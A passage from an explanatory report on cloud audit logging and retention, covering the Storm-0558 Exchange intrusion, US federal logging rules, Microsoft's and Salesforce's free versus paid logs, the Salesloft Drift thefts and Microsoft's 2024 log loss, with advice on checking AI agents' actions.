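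GAO made 20 recommendations to 19 agencies, many of them to fully implement the logging rules. Sixteen agencies agreed, and the other three neither agreed nor disagreed. The inspector general of the US Agency for International Development had made a similar recommendation that September, and the agency planned to finish by the end of the year.

### The 2026 replacement

OMB's director rescinded M-21-31 on 22 May 2026 in a new memorandum, M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*. In it, Vought (2026) credited the old rules with improving agencies' basic capabilities, but judged that some of them, such as keeping vast quantities of data "without clear utility", had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. This fits what agencies told GAO in 2023.

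Agencies must now keep their logs immediately searchable for six months and retrievable for a year, though they may have to restore them from cold storage first. The memorandum also requires logs that identify data events for items that someone accessed, modified or destroyed. This is clearer than the 2021 list, because an agency that collects only CloudTrail's management events would not meet the requirement.

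The scoring is also more forgiving. Agencies report the percentage of their systems at each level, so one old system no longer determines the whole agency's result. However, the levels do not quite match the minimum requirements, which call for six months of searchable logs. Level 3, the highest level with an initial deadline, requires only three months, and only Level 4 requires six.

The deadlines run from the publication of detailed guidance by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which was due by 20 August 2026. Agencies then have 320 days to reach Level 3, so they would have until July 2027 if the guidance was published on the due date.

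A year of logs would have covered the nine months between the first infected Orion updates and their discovery. It would miss the first three months of an intrusion that went unnoticed for 15 months, which the 30-month rule would have covered. Vought's trade-off still seems reasonable, since a 30-month rule that most agencies cannot follow protects very little. Requiring 30 months only for a short list of the most useful logs, such as those of permission changes and file deletions, would keep the benefit at a lower cost.

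### A question 210 days later

Suppose a company's agent finished a task on 1 March 2026 that involved all the services in the table. On 27 September, 210 days later, the company discovers that an outside contractor has had access to its files and wants to know whether the agent was responsible. If the company kept the default periods and exported nothing, this is what remains:

| Log | Entries from 1 March expire | Still there on 27 September? |
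|---|---|---|
| AWS Event history | 30 May 2026 | No |
| Google's _Required bucket | 5 April 2027 | Yes |
| Google's _Default bucket | 31 March 2026 | No |
| Azure Activity log | 30 May 2026 | No |
| Microsoft 365, standard licence | 28 August 2026 | No |
| Microsoft 365, premium licence | 1 March 2027 for email, SharePoint, OneDrive and sign-in records; 28 August 2026 for other services | Yes for the named services, no for others |

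The company can find out whether the agent changed permissions on a Google storage bucket, but not whether it did the same on AWS or Azure. For SharePoint, the answer depends on the licence. Microsoft assigns premium licences to individual users, so the company should check whether the account the agent used had one on 1 March.

Exporting can turn every "no" in the table into a "yes" if it began before the entries expired and the company kept the copies. On AWS, exporting requires a trail. Google's equivalent is a sink, a rule that sends new log entries elsewhere. Azure customers can export the Activity log with a diagnostic setting, and Microsoft 365 customers can use the API, which was already available in 2021. The copies don't help if the destination bucket is set to delete files after 90 days.

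If the company had thought of this only after the task, it could still have copied the entries that remained. In mid-May, for example, it could have saved the AWS permission changes by downloading Event history, but Google's Data Access entries would have expired six weeks earlier. Google customers can manually copy stored entries to a storage bucket, and the originals stay in the log until they expire.

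A company that cannot afford to keep all its logs can match the agent's change record against them within 30 days of each task, before the shortest retention period in the table ends, and keep the matched entries with the record. Storing those entries costs almost nothing. They will answer later questions about the actions the company matched, but not about other accounts. An investigator who suspects in September that somebody else gave the contractor access will still need the full logs from March.

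## 2023: the Storm-0558 intrusion and the log that revealed it

In June 2023, the US State Department noticed that hackers were reading its officials' email. It could do so because it paid Microsoft for a premium licence, which included a log event called MailItemsAccessed that records access to messages. Microsoft's basic log did not include this event, which had also been missing from it during the SolarWinds intrusions. Few if any of the other victims had the premium licence, and only Microsoft could identify most of them.

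### Forged tokens

The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of US government and industry experts, found that a hacking group with ties to the Chinese government had broken into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558. Its victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

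When a person signs in to Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, Microsoft issues a token that the person's software presents as proof of identity. Microsoft signs each token with a secret key so that nobody else can make one. Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts, and it used the key to make its own tokens, so it did not need anyone's password. Because of a flaw in Exchange Online's checks, these tokens also worked for government and company mailboxes, so the hackers could open essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

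Exchange Online accepted the hackers as valid users, much as a cloud service would accept an agent that uses an employee's access key. Anyone looking for Storm-0558 in the log had to check fields other than the account name.

### How the State Department noticed

The State Department's G5 licence, the government version of Microsoft's E5, included Purview Audit (Premium), the product that gave customers the MailItemsAccessed log. The department's security staff had spent three years dealing with unusual access to mailboxes. They used the log to list every application that opened mailboxes and learn how each one normally behaved, then wrote rules, including one they called "Big Yellow Taxi", that raised an alert when an application's behaviour changed or a new one appeared.

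An unusual AppId, the field that identifies the program accessing the mail, revealed the intrusion. *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), an advisory from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, describes MailItemsAccessed events with an AppId that did not normally access mail at the affected agency.

According to the Board, State's staff detected anomalies in access to the mail systems on Thursday 15 June. The next day they saw several alerts from the Big Yellow Taxi rule. The rule had raised false alarms before, and this activity could also have been normal. Staff rated it a moderate-level event but investigated anyway, and they contacted Microsoft the same day. They worked through the holiday weekend and by 19 June had found that the hackers had accessed six accounts, including those of people preparing Secretary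 of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing.

The Board does not specify which data revealed the anomalies on the first day. If they came from another log, the premium log would look less important. However, CISA's *Microsoft Expanded Cloud Logs Implementation Playbook* (2025) says the department used its in-house detection tool on 15 June and that the tool relied on premium logging, so the first anomalies probably came from the same log as the alerts.

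The department told the FBI on 21 June that the hackers had been in its mailboxes since 13 June. If that date is right, the department noticed them within about two days. But it could not shut them out by itself. Microsoft invalidated the stolen key on 24 June, eight days after the department's 16 June report. According to the Board, six more compromised accounts were discovered in the last four of those days.

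State later found one more compromised account through an analysis of a server that the hackers were renting. The US government had obtained a copy of the server's disk. The Board does not explain why the department's own log had not already revealed the compromise. The account may have lacked the premium licence, which Microsoft assigns user by user, or analysts may have overlooked the entries. Although the department had the best log that Microsoft sold, it needed a second record to complete the list of compromised accounts.

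### The victims without the log

The security company Volexity worked for another affected organization, which had an E3 licence, the tier below E5. Microsoft had notified the organization of unauthorized access, but Volexity's president, Steven Adair, wrote that "we could not find any corroborating evidence", SC Media reported. He blamed the licence, which generally did not include MailItemsAccessed.

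E3 customers did have some mailbox records. *MailItemsAccessed Woes* (Hudak, 2024) lists events for copying, moving and deleting messages, which can show that an intruder interacted with particular emails. Hudak, who investigates email break-ins at TrustedSec, could not establish what triggered another event, "Update". An intruder who only reads mail may leave none of these entries. According to Hudak, an investigator can then say only that the intruder may have accessed the victim's email.

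These customers could not simply turn on the missing event. Office 365 for IT Pros (2023) reports that Microsoft's software returned an error when it tried to enable the event for a mailbox without the right licence.

Microsoft told the Commerce Department about the intrusion on 23 June and activated the premium log, which captured only new activity. Microsoft could not supply earlier MailItemsAccessed entries because it had never collected them. It did share parts of the department's other audit logs and some network addresses to search for. Microsoft first reported that the hackers had accessed Commerce's data on 21 June, but logs it provided later showed that the first access was on 6 June, 17 days before anyone told the department. Commerce had no mailbox-access log of its own to check either date against.

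Britain's National Cyber Security Centre could not verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity, because the British victims also lacked the premium log.

It is not entirely clear how Microsoft found these victims. CISA attributes the discovery to MailItemsAccessed events that had unexpected application identifiers, which is hard to reconcile with the Cyber Safety Review Board's finding that few if any victims besides State had paid for the log. Microsoft told Commerce that some of its information came from extra logging available only to its own teams. Microsoft also knew which key had been stolen, and its systems had stopped signing tokens with that key, so any token signed with it was forged. Microsoft seems more likely to have found most of the victims through these tokens, since that method did not depend on the victims' licences. Microsoft therefore had evidence of activity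 that its customers could not find in their own logs.

### What MailItemsAccessed records

When Microsoft first announced the event, it promised "comprehensive forensic coverage of mailbox accesses", according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Exchange Online Promises Forensic Coverage of Mailbox Accesses* (2019). Microsoft withdrew the feature in March 2019 and later sold a version that covers every common way of connecting to a mailbox, but its entries are less detailed than the promise suggests.

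The detail in an entry depends on the type of access. Outlook on a Windows or Mac computer downloads whole folders of mail, which Microsoft calls a sync. Recording every downloaded message would produce an enormous number of entries, so Exchange Online records only the folder. Microsoft advises investigators to assume that an intruder who synced a folder has everything in it. If the intruder then reads the downloaded messages offline, the log won't record it.

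Microsoft uses the term "bind" for opening an individual message, for example in a web browser. A bind entry contains the message's unique identifier, so an investigator can find and read the message. Exchange Online combines all the binds from a two-minute period into one entry, which also records how many there were. Storm-0558 used the web version of Outlook, so the State Department's log should have identified individual messages.

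For both types of entry, Exchange Online records that a program accessed the message or folder, whether or not a person looked at it.

NVISO's *What Did the Attacker Read?* (2025) shows how an investigator uses these entries, in an invented case based on past ones. A company's finance mailbox has a suspicious sign-in from an unfamiliar address. The sync entries mix the employee's normal use with the attacker's, but the Outlook version number goes down and then up again. Updates should only raise it, so a second computer is probably involved. The entries from the suspicious version show that the attacker copied the inbox, sent items, junk mail and deleted items, so the investigator has to treat every message in those folders as stolen.

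### Repeated access

Exchange Online is also meant to log only the first of any repeated accesses to a message within an hour, unless details such as the network address, client type, folder or session differ. The log is therefore good evidence of which messages somebody accessed, but poor evidence of how often. According to NVISO, some duplicates still get through, so investigators should count distinct message identifiers to find out how many messages an intruder accessed.

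AppId, the field that revealed the Storm-0558 intrusion, is not on Microsoft's list of details that, when they differ, keep a log entry from being filtered out. This may rarely matter, because two programs would normally have different sessions or client descriptions, which are on the list. But a company whose agent shares a session with an employee's mail program should test whether both programs appear in the log.

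Suppose an agent opens 40 supplier invoices in a finance mailbox through Microsoft's API and keeps a list of their identifiers. A reviewer could compare that list with the bind entries and find any message that appears in only one of them, but could not confirm that the agent opened each invoice only once. An agent change record would not normally include these reads, because opening a message changes nothing. The company would need a record of them if a confidential price later leaked and somebody asked whether the agent had seen it.

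### When a mailbox is too busy

The June 2024 version of Microsoft's *Use MailItemsAccessed to investigate compromised accounts* described a more serious limit. If a mailbox generated more than 1,000 MailItemsAccessed records in less than 24 hours, Exchange Online stopped recording this event for the next 24 hours. Microsoft calls this throttling. It applied only to binds, and Exchange Online still recorded other events, such as message deletions. The IsThrottled field marked when throttling happened. Microsoft advised investigators who found this mark to assume that the intruder had accessed everything in the mailbox.

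Microsoft said that fewer than 1 percent of mailboxes were throttled. CISA pointed out that throttling may itself be a sign of an intrusion, so the throttled mailboxes could include many of the ones an investigator cares about.

It is unclear whether the limit still exists. The Microsoft page no longer mentioned it in April 2026, but Microsoft does not seem to have announced its removal. NVISO described it as current in October 2025. Elastic, a security software company, also describes it as current in its detection rule *M365 Exchange Mailbox Items Accessed Excessively* (2025), last updated in April 2026. Investigators should keep checking for the mark, which takes one search.

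Microsoft counted records towards the limit, while Elastic counts mailbox items. If each two-minute period produces one record, a single session working in one folder could produce at most 720 records a day, below the limit of 1,000, however many messages it opened. If the limit applies to messages, an agent sorting a busy inbox could reach it in minutes, and for the next day the log would omit anything else it opened. A company that plans to rely on this log for an agent should have the agent open 2,000 test messages and check which ones appear in the log.

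The Board does not mention throttling. The hackers took an average of about 4,600 emails from each of the State Department's 13 known compromised accounts, so some of those mailboxes may have hit the limit. If they did, and the department counted the stolen emails from this log, the true number could be higher than 60,000.

Even when the entries exist, a search may not return them all. Microsoft announced in *Change in behavior of the HighCompleteness parameter in the Search-UnifiedAuditLog cmdlet* (2024) that, from late January 2025, one of its main search commands would always use a slower, more complete mode. Until then, users had to select that mode, so an investigator whose ordinary search found nothing in 2023 had good reason to search again.

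### What Microsoft could not find out

Microsoft also lacked some of the logs it needed. Its *Mitigation for China-based threat actor activity*, published in July 2023, dated the start of the intrusion to 15 May. The Board heard that the standard practice was to keep logs for only 30 days, so the intrusion may have begun earlier. The State Department reported the intrusion on 16 June, 30 days after 17 May, so the published start date is suspiciously close to the earliest date such logs would have covered.

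Some evidence supports Microsoft's date. The hackers set up their first known server for the operation on 15 May, and Microsoft's review of its logs from that month dated the first malicious activity to some days after that. But the hackers could have used earlier servers that nobody has identified. When the first sign of an intruder falls near the start of the retention period, an investigator should suspect that older entries have expired.

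How Storm-0558 stole the signing key is less clear. In September 2023, Microsoft (2023) said that the group had probably used an engineer's account to take the key from a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. Microsoft acknowledged that, because of its log retention policies, it had no logs with specific evidence of the theft. By November it had told the Board that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but it did not correct its public account until 12 March 2024, six months after publishing it.

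The Board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. CISA later gave the date as late 2021 but did not explain how it knew, so the Board's conclusion seems more reliable. Storm-0558 is known to have been inside Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021. If the group took the key then and Microsoft's systems recorded the theft, keeping logs for the 30 months that M-21-31 required of federal agencies would have preserved the relevant entries until at least October 2023.

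### Was the log necessary, and was it enough?

In their July 2023 advisory, CISA and the FBI wrote that they were "not aware of other audit logs or events that would have detected this activity". This is weaker than a finding that no such log existed, and they wrote it less than a month after the discovery. Volexity's investigators had been hired to look for this intrusion and had Microsoft's warning, but they found nothing in the E3 logs, which supports the agencies' statement.

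CISA also copied the hackers' method of downloading mail in a test, using tokens generated through Outlook on the web because it did not have the stolen key. From this it judged that the hackers could not have avoided generating MailItemsAccessed entries. A later examination of the hackers' tools confirmed that the test had reproduced everything except the token forgery. The test does not rule out other ways of detecting the hackers, but it shows that the State Department's success did not depend on the hackers making a mistake that left a trace in this log.

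A customer therefore seems to have needed the paid log to detect this intrusion, but Microsoft did not. The Board found that Microsoft could probably have detected or stopped the hackers itself if it had set up alerts for tokens that did not match how its own systems made tokens.

The Board wrote, however, that "just purchasing the additional logging alone would not have been enough." It added that few organizations analysed the log in detail and that smaller ones would find it difficult. The State Department also needed a picture of normal activity, a rule that compared new entries with it, and staff who were willing to investigate a moderate alert from a rule that had given false alarms before. If they had dismissed the alerts on 16 June, the hackers would have kept reading email, even with the same entries in the log.

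This conclusion rests on how the department found the hackers, since no known victim had the log but not the rule. Such a victim would be the best test of how much the rule mattered. Still, without a rule, people probably wouldn't have noticed a few odd application identifiers in such a large log. The Board recommended that providers stop charging extra for logs like this one, and Microsoft has since added MailItemsAccessed to its standard tier, but customers still have to write and maintain their own rules.

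An alert rule matters much less once somebody knows what to look for. If Commerce had already had the premium log when Microsoft called on 23 June, its staff could have searched it that day for the suspicious application identifiers, and they would probably have found the 6 June access themselves. A reviewer checking an agent's work already knows which account the agent used and roughly when, so they mostly need the log entries to exist.

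Agents may make detection harder, though. The Big Yellow Taxi alert worked because the State Department knew which applications normally opened its mailboxes. If a company gives a new agent access to email every few weeks, unfamiliar identifiers will keep appearing in its log, and each will look much like Storm-0558 did until somebody checks it. The company can avoid most of these false alarms by giving each agent its own identifier and adding it to the list of expected applications before the agent opens any mail.

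## 2023 to 2025: which logs became free and which stayed paid or off

In July 2023, the month it disclosed the Storm-0558 intrusion, Microsoft promised to give standard-tier customers MailItemsAccessed, the log event that had revealed the intrusion. By June 2024 they had it, along with 29 other kinds of event, and Microsoft had doubled their retention period to 180 days. Customers still have to switch on some of the new events, and Microsoft still charges to keep entries longer. Many other software companies charge extra for audit logs, and the US government has asked them to stop but has not required them to.

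### What Microsoft gave away

Microsoft announced the change on 19 July 2023 in *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*. In it, CISA's director, Jen Easterly, said her agency had been working with Microsoft for over a year, so the talks began well before the intrusion. Practical 365's *Penetration of Corporate User Account Led to Data Loss and Exploitation* attributes the decision to the intrusion, but the intrusion probably settled an argument that was already under way.

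In October 2023, Microsoft named the 30 event types. Half came from Teams, its chat and meeting service, and 11 came from its video service and workplace social network. One was a SharePoint search event, and three came from Exchange: MailItemsAccessed, a search event, and Send, which records that an account sent a message.

Send is the most useful of these for checking an agent's changes, but CISA's list of the fields that matter to most investigations doesn't include the recipients. It does include the subject line and the names and sizes of attachments. CISA tells investigators to find the recipients by using the message identifier in the log entry to look up the message itself. A reviewer who wants to know where an agent sent a price list should do this soon after the task, while the message still exists.

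Customers had to wait for the new events. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Purview Audit Standard Perks May Not Arrive Until 2024* (2023) quoted a security architect, Nathan McNulty, who expected the mail events to reach the standard tier only in September 2024. Microsoft started with a pilot group of federal agencies, and in February 2024 CISA announced that every agency using Microsoft's audit product would get the events, whatever its licence. Commercial customers had them by May, and Microsoft finished the rollout in June, earlier than McNulty had expected.

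Casey Kahsen of Microsoft attributed the slow pace to a phased rollout, which let the company monitor the capacity of its own systems (*CISA, OMB, ONCD and Microsoft collaborate on new logging playbook*, 2024). He also warned agencies to expect up to ten times as much data if they copy the audit log into their own analysis software, and to plan for the cost.

### What customers still had to switch on

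The two search events record the words someone typed into the search box in Outlook or SharePoint, which can show what an intruder was looking for. Microsoft called them critical but left them off by default. CISA's playbook, released to federal agencies in February 2024 and to the public in January 2025, explains how to turn them on.

An administrator has to switch on logging of email searches one mailbox at a time. Microsoft maintains a default set of events for each mailbox, divided by whether the owner, a delegate or an administrator is acting. When Microsoft adds an event to the set, mailboxes that use the set start recording it automatically. Switching on the search event stops these automatic updates for the owner's actions, so someone has to add any later events manually. The mailbox still records everything it did before, plus searches.

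The same rule may have left some mailboxes without MailItemsAccessed. If an administrator customized a mailbox's audit settings in 2021, the mailbox may have dropped out of the default set and so missed the new event in 2024. CISA suggests checking each mailbox's settings and then searching the log for a recent MailItemsAccessed entry. The search is the better check because it tests whether entries reach the log. A company should run this search for any mailbox an agent will use, before the agent starts.

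The search event covers only searches by the mailbox's owner, and CISA lists only Outlook and the Windows 10 Mail app as triggering it. Even with the event turned on, an agent that searches as a delegate or through Microsoft's API will probably leave no record of its search terms.

In January 2025, smaller businesses with Microsoft 365 Business Basic, Standard or Premium had access to the audit log, but it was off until they enabled it. CISA said Microsoft would turn it on by default in the future. By May 2026, Microsoft described the standard log as on by default for organizations with "the appropriate subscription". A small business can't tell from that description whether its subscription qualifies, but it could check whether the log is on by searching for a recent entry.

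### What Microsoft still charges for

The premium tier's main advantage is now longer retention. It keeps email, file and sign-in logs for a year, or ten years with an add-on. This affects federal agencies in particular, since the May 2026 logging rules require them to be able to retrieve a year of logs. The standard tier keeps entries for only 180 days, so an agency using it has to export them before then.

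Premium customers can also write their own retention policies, by service, activity or user. These can lengthen the retention period or shorten it to as little as seven days, so a reviewer at a premium customer should check its policies before assuming that last autumn's entries still exist.

The export API starts at 2,000 requests a minute for both tiers, but premium customers get about twice the capacity. The extra capacity could matter to a large company copying its whole log, but probably not to one that wants only the entries for a single agent.

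Some details within log entries also remain premium. These include the message's sensitivity label in MailItemsAccessed entries, which few investigations will depend on, and a field called AppAccessContext in entries for 13 Teams events, including sending and reading messages. Judging by its name, this field describes the application through which somebody acted. If so, a standard customer could see that an employee's account had posted a message but might not be able to tell whether the employee or an agent using the account had done it. A company that plans to let agents post in Teams can check this by sending a test message and looking at the entry.

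In December 2025, Microsoft offered the premium log in a suite of compliance products starting at $12 per user per month. For 500 users that comes to

500 × $12 × 12 = $72,000 a year

Microsoft licenses users individually, so a company whose agent works through one user account might need only one licence, at $144 a year. Microsoft's pages make the choice harder because they still list visibility into "when mail items were accessed" as a premium feature, almost two years after standard customers started receiving that event.

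### What the US government asked for

Under CISA's secure-by-design guidance, technology providers should supply "high-quality audit logs to customers at no extra charge or additional configuration." Microsoft's change goes a long way towards removing the extra charge, but search events still require additional configuration.

In 2024, the Cyber Safety Review Board similarly recommended that cloud providers adopt a minimum standard for default audit logging without extra charge, as a "baseline and routine service offering" (quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft slammed for "cascade of security failures" during 2023 email breach response*). The providers were to define the standard with CISA, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*.

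The closest thing to such a standard is probably CISA and the FBI's *Product Security Bad Practices* (2025). It covers software used in critical infrastructure and says it is dangerous for the baseline version to lack the logs needed to investigate common intrusions. It says customers should get, at minimum, logs of configuration changes, sign-ins and access to data, and that cloud services should keep them for at least six months. A provider that left data events off could hardly meet this guidance, but it is non-binding.

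In May 2024, CISA also launched the *Secure by Design Pledge*, a public promise for companies to sign. One of its seven goals is to improve, within a year of signing, customers' ability to gather evidence of intrusions. Its examples include free logs and six months of free retention, about what Microsoft had already agreed to. However, a company can also show progress by publishing its retention policy or a plan for better logs, so it could meet the goal without giving any customer a new log entry. CISA does not check whether companies keep the promise.

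There is little evidence of what signatories did about logging. In June 2025, CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* listed ten companies, and only one report, from Cloudflare, had audit logs in its title. *Automatic Audit Logs*, by Devadoss, Phugat and Shepherd, described making the company's logs "automatic". All three of AWS's reports were about sign-in security. Titles may not show all the work on logs, since a general progress report may have a section on them, and some companies may have improved theirs without telling CISA. Still, companies seem to have found the sign-in goal easier to report on. Requiring a second proof of identity at sign-in protects customers without making the provider give up anything it sells.

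The pledge grew from 68 signatories at its launch to 367 by mid-2026, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal*, but it is still voluntary. The government's logging rules of May 2026 may put more pressure on providers, even though they bind only agencies, because an agency that must have data events has a reason to avoid a service that can't supply them. The rules don't require these logs to be free, so a provider could satisfy them by selling the agency a higher tier.

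### How other services divide their logs

Salesforce, which makes software that companies use to track customers and sales, provides few logs for free. The division below between free and paid logs comes from its *Access and Use Your Event Log Files* and its guide for investigators.

| | Standard licence | Event Monitoring add-on |
|---|---|---|
| Types of event | Seven | More than 50 |
| How long Salesforce keeps the files | 24 hours | Up to one year |
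| Sign-ins | Yes | Yes |
| Use of the API | Total number of calls | Individual calls and queries |
| Exported reports and downloaded files | No | Yes |
| Which records a query returned | No | Yes, if the customer has set up real-time events |

Salesforce says that some organizations buy real-time events (the last row) without realizing they also have to configure them. Only these events identify the individual records taken through the API, so a customer who hadn't configured them would learn what a thief requested but not exactly which records the thief received.

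Salesforce gave the default retention period for the paid add-on as 30 days in July 2026, but by September its *Using Event Monitoring* gave it as one year. Customers can adjust the period, so a company that bought the add-on before the change should check its own setting.

In an example invented by Salesforce, an intruder updates 593 contacts. The software splits the request into three, so the paid log has three entries, for 200, 193 and 200 contacts. If an agent had reported the same update, a reviewer with the paid log could add up the entries to confirm the total. Salesforce recommends using a separate history of changes to chosen fields, or comparing backups, to see what changed in each contact. A reviewer with only the standard event files would see the updates as part of a day's count of API calls, and would have one day to look at the files.

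Other companies make the log part of a more expensive plan. The Audit Log Wall of Shame, a public list that security engineers can add to, names 16 products whose makers it criticizes, nearly all of them for charging. Its entries date from around 2024, so some of these terms may have changed:

- Slack provided audit logs only on Enterprise Grid, its plan for large companies.
- Zendesk and Notion also kept theirs for enterprise customers.
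- GitHub gave customers on more expensive plans better logs.

AWS is also on the list, because it charges by volume, but that seems much less objectionable. Logging the storage agent's work on AWS would cost almost nothing, whereas a ten-person company would have had to move to Slack's enterprise plan to log a single message.

CircleCI, which builds and tests software, lets customers on the free plan request their audit logs once a day and paying customers three times a day, according to its *Why I can't request audit logs*. Each request can cover up to 30 days and start as much as a year back, depending on the organization's retention period. One request a day is too slow for watching an intruder but enough for checking what an agent did the day before.

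### Who should pay?

Critics regard basic logs as a safety feature, like the seat belts in Representative Langevin's 2021 comparison. Practical 365 cites the Storm-0558 victims who lacked MailItemsAccessed logs because they were a paid feature. Customers who can least afford the premium tier are also unlikely to have other ways to detect an intruder.

Microsoft argues that customers should have a choice because they differ in how long they need logs, where they want to keep them and which tools they use to analyse them. Storage costs money, so if every customer gets every log, those who never look at theirs help to pay for those who do. Microsoft also points out that logs do not themselves prevent attacks, so a small company with a limited budget might do better to spend it on sign-in security.

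Kahsen's warning gives the providers another argument, because free logs can still be expensive for the customer. A company that pays for its analysis software by volume could see that bill rise tenfold after a change it didn't ask for. But as long as Microsoft records the new events, the company could leave them out of its own software and search them in Microsoft's log when it needs them.

The critics' best reply is that after an intrusion, a customer can still buy better analysis or hire someone to do it, but cannot buy log entries that the provider never wrote, as the Commerce Department found in 2023.

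Salesforce's practice also weakens the argument that storage costs justify charging for logs. Customers without the add-on can request certain logs from the previous 30 days, and some buy the add-on after an incident because it lets them search the previous 30 days immediately. Salesforce must therefore already store at least some of these events for customers who don't pay, so it charges mostly for access. This is better for customers than Microsoft's old system, which never created the entries.

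Neither company publishes what its logs cost to run, so it is hard to say how much of the price is profit. Microsoft gave everyone 30 event types at no additional charge, which suggests it could afford the cost. But it is one of the richest companies in the world, and a small software company might struggle to do the same.

The two sides disagree less than the name "Wall of Shame" suggests. The list's standard is that detailed logs should be part of the core product "or reasonably priced", and CISA asks for only six months of free retention. It would be sensible for providers to record changes and access to sensitive data by default, keep the entries for about six months, and charge for longer storage, faster export and analysis. Microsoft is now fairly close to this, apart from the search events and the Teams field, but Salesforce is still far from it.

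### The Salesloft Drift thefts

A large theft of Salesforce data in 2025 can help us judge how much a missing paid log matters. Many companies had connected Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for company websites, to their Salesforce accounts. SC Media reported that thieves stole the tokens Drift used for these connections and downloaded data from more than 700 organizations between 8 and 18 August.

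*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), written for Google's threat intelligence group, describes how the thieves counted the records of each type, such as accounts and support cases, and queried the ones they wanted. They then searched the stolen data for passwords and for keys to other services, including AWS. They also deleted the query jobs, Salesforce's records of the export tasks they had run, but this did not affect the event logs.

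A victim that looked only at its list of jobs could therefore have concluded that nothing had happened. Larsen and colleagues told victims to look instead at the Event Monitoring logs, including the UniqueQuery event, which contains the text of each query. These logs come with the add-on. *AIDF Three Minutes Fourteen Days*, a paper by the cyber-risk software company Kovrr, describes having them as "a purchase rather than a default" and gives this as the most likely reason a given company isn't monitoring them. No Salesforce log, paid or free, could have shown how the thieves got the tokens, because they took them from Salesloft's systems.

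Some victims worked out much of what the thieves had done. Cloudflare established that the thieves copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes and then tried to delete the copying job, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce. Cloudflare also confirmed that they took nothing beyond those cases. Workday listed the kinds of information the thieves' searches had reached, including business contacts and basic details of support cases.

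We can't tell from these accounts how victims without the add-on fared, because companies with good logs are more likely to publish a detailed reconstruction, and a company that couldn't work out what it had lost has little reason to say so. No victim in the public accounts blamed a missing Event Monitoring licence, whereas Volexity did blame its client's Microsoft licence in 2023.

A victim without the add-on had other ways to find out. Larsen and colleagues advised victims to ask Salesforce for the specific queries the thieves had used, so Salesforce evidently had them. Cloudflare learned that it was a victim on 23 August. Under the current 24-hour limit, the free log files from the days of the theft would have been gone by then. If customers could already request 30 days of logs, the earliest entries, from 8 August, would have been available until 7 September, so a company that found out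 when Cloudflare did would have had 15 days to request them.

It could also have looked up Drift's permissions and assumed that the thieves took everything Drift could read. That assumption would overstate the loss at most companies, but it might not have changed their response. Cloudflare had reconstructed the theft in detail and still told customers to treat anything they had shared in its support cases as compromised. Workday urged all its customers to replace any credentials they had sent in support cases, though it judged that the thieves had reached only a very small part of its data.

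The missing log therefore probably mattered less here than in the Storm-0558 intrusion. Without it, victims would have been slower and more dependent on Salesforce, but Salesforce could still supply at least some of the evidence. It is unknown how many of the 700 lacked the log, or how many asked Salesforce for evidence in time.

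## 2024 and 2025: entries missing from logs that were switched on and paid for

A customer can buy the most expensive licence, switch on every log and still have entries missing, because the provider's logging system can fail. In September 2024, a bug at Microsoft destroyed some of the logs for several cloud services. In 2025, outside researchers found two faults in how Microsoft logged activity involving its AI assistants, and Microsoft decided not to tell customers about one of them. Customers had little chance of noticing these problems from the logs alone.

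### The September 2024 loss

Microsoft's servers run small programs that collect log data, save it in a local cache and upload it to a central platform. Microsoft calls them monitoring agents, but they are not AI agents. Around 23:00 UTC on 2 September 2024, some of them began to get stuck.

According to Microsoft's own review, quoted in Digitpatrox's *Microsoft warns it lost some customer’s security logs for a month*, the company had changed its log collection service to address a limit in it. After the change, if the service told a program to switch its upload address several times in quick succession during an upload, parts of the program could wait for one another indefinitely. The program then kept collecting data and saving it to the cache but uploaded nothing.

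Restarting the program fixed this, and it then uploaded the entries still in its cache, which arrived late. But the cache had a fixed size, and once it was full, new data overwrote the oldest. Microsoft said the overwritten data was "not recoverable".

Microsoft detected the problem on 5 September. By 19 September it was restarting the programs or their servers periodically, as Petri's *Microsoft Loses Over Two Weeks of Security Logs for Cloud Services* describes, and it later reversed the change that had caused the trouble. Mitiga's *How Missing Logs Impact Cloud Security* (2024) gives these dates for each service:

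| Service | What was incomplete | Dates in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Entra (sign-ins and identities) | Sign-in and activity logs | 5 September to 3 October |
| Sentinel (security monitoring) | Security alerts | 5 September to 3 October |
| Azure Monitor | Diagnostic logs | 5 September to 3 October |
| Azure Healthcare APIs | Diagnostic logs | 7 to 20 September |
| Azure Logic Apps (automated tasks) | Platform logs | 8 to 20 September |
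| Azure Trusted Signing (signatures for software) | Signing logs | 8 to 27 September |
| Power Platform | Some figures in reports | 9 to 19 September |
| Azure Virtual Desktop | Application logs | 14 to 29 September |

The gaps start three to twelve days after the bug did. This fits Microsoft's explanation, since a stuck program would lose no entries until its cache filled. It is unclear what share of the entries disappeared.

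Checking a second Microsoft product might not have revealed the missing entries, because Entra's logs also flow through Azure Monitor into Sentinel, Purview and Defender for Cloud. A customer who checked one against another could have been comparing two copies of the same incomplete data. Microsoft also undercharged for Trusted Signing, presumably because it calculates those bills from the signing logs, so the bills might have matched the incomplete logs.

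Microsoft told customers through the Microsoft 365 Message Center, Azure Service Health or both. It created the Message Center notice on 3 October, four weeks after detecting the problem. According to cloudscout.one's *Partially incomplete log data due to monitoring agent issue* (2024), the notice was a data privacy message, which only a Global Administrator or someone with a special privacy role could open. Stewart broke the story for Business Insider that month in *Microsoft tells customers it lost log data for key security products*.

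A Microsoft vice president, John Sheehan, said the company had contacted all affected customers. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two customers that had lost data and had not been notified. Both accounts could be true if an administrator received the notice but didn't pass it to the security team.

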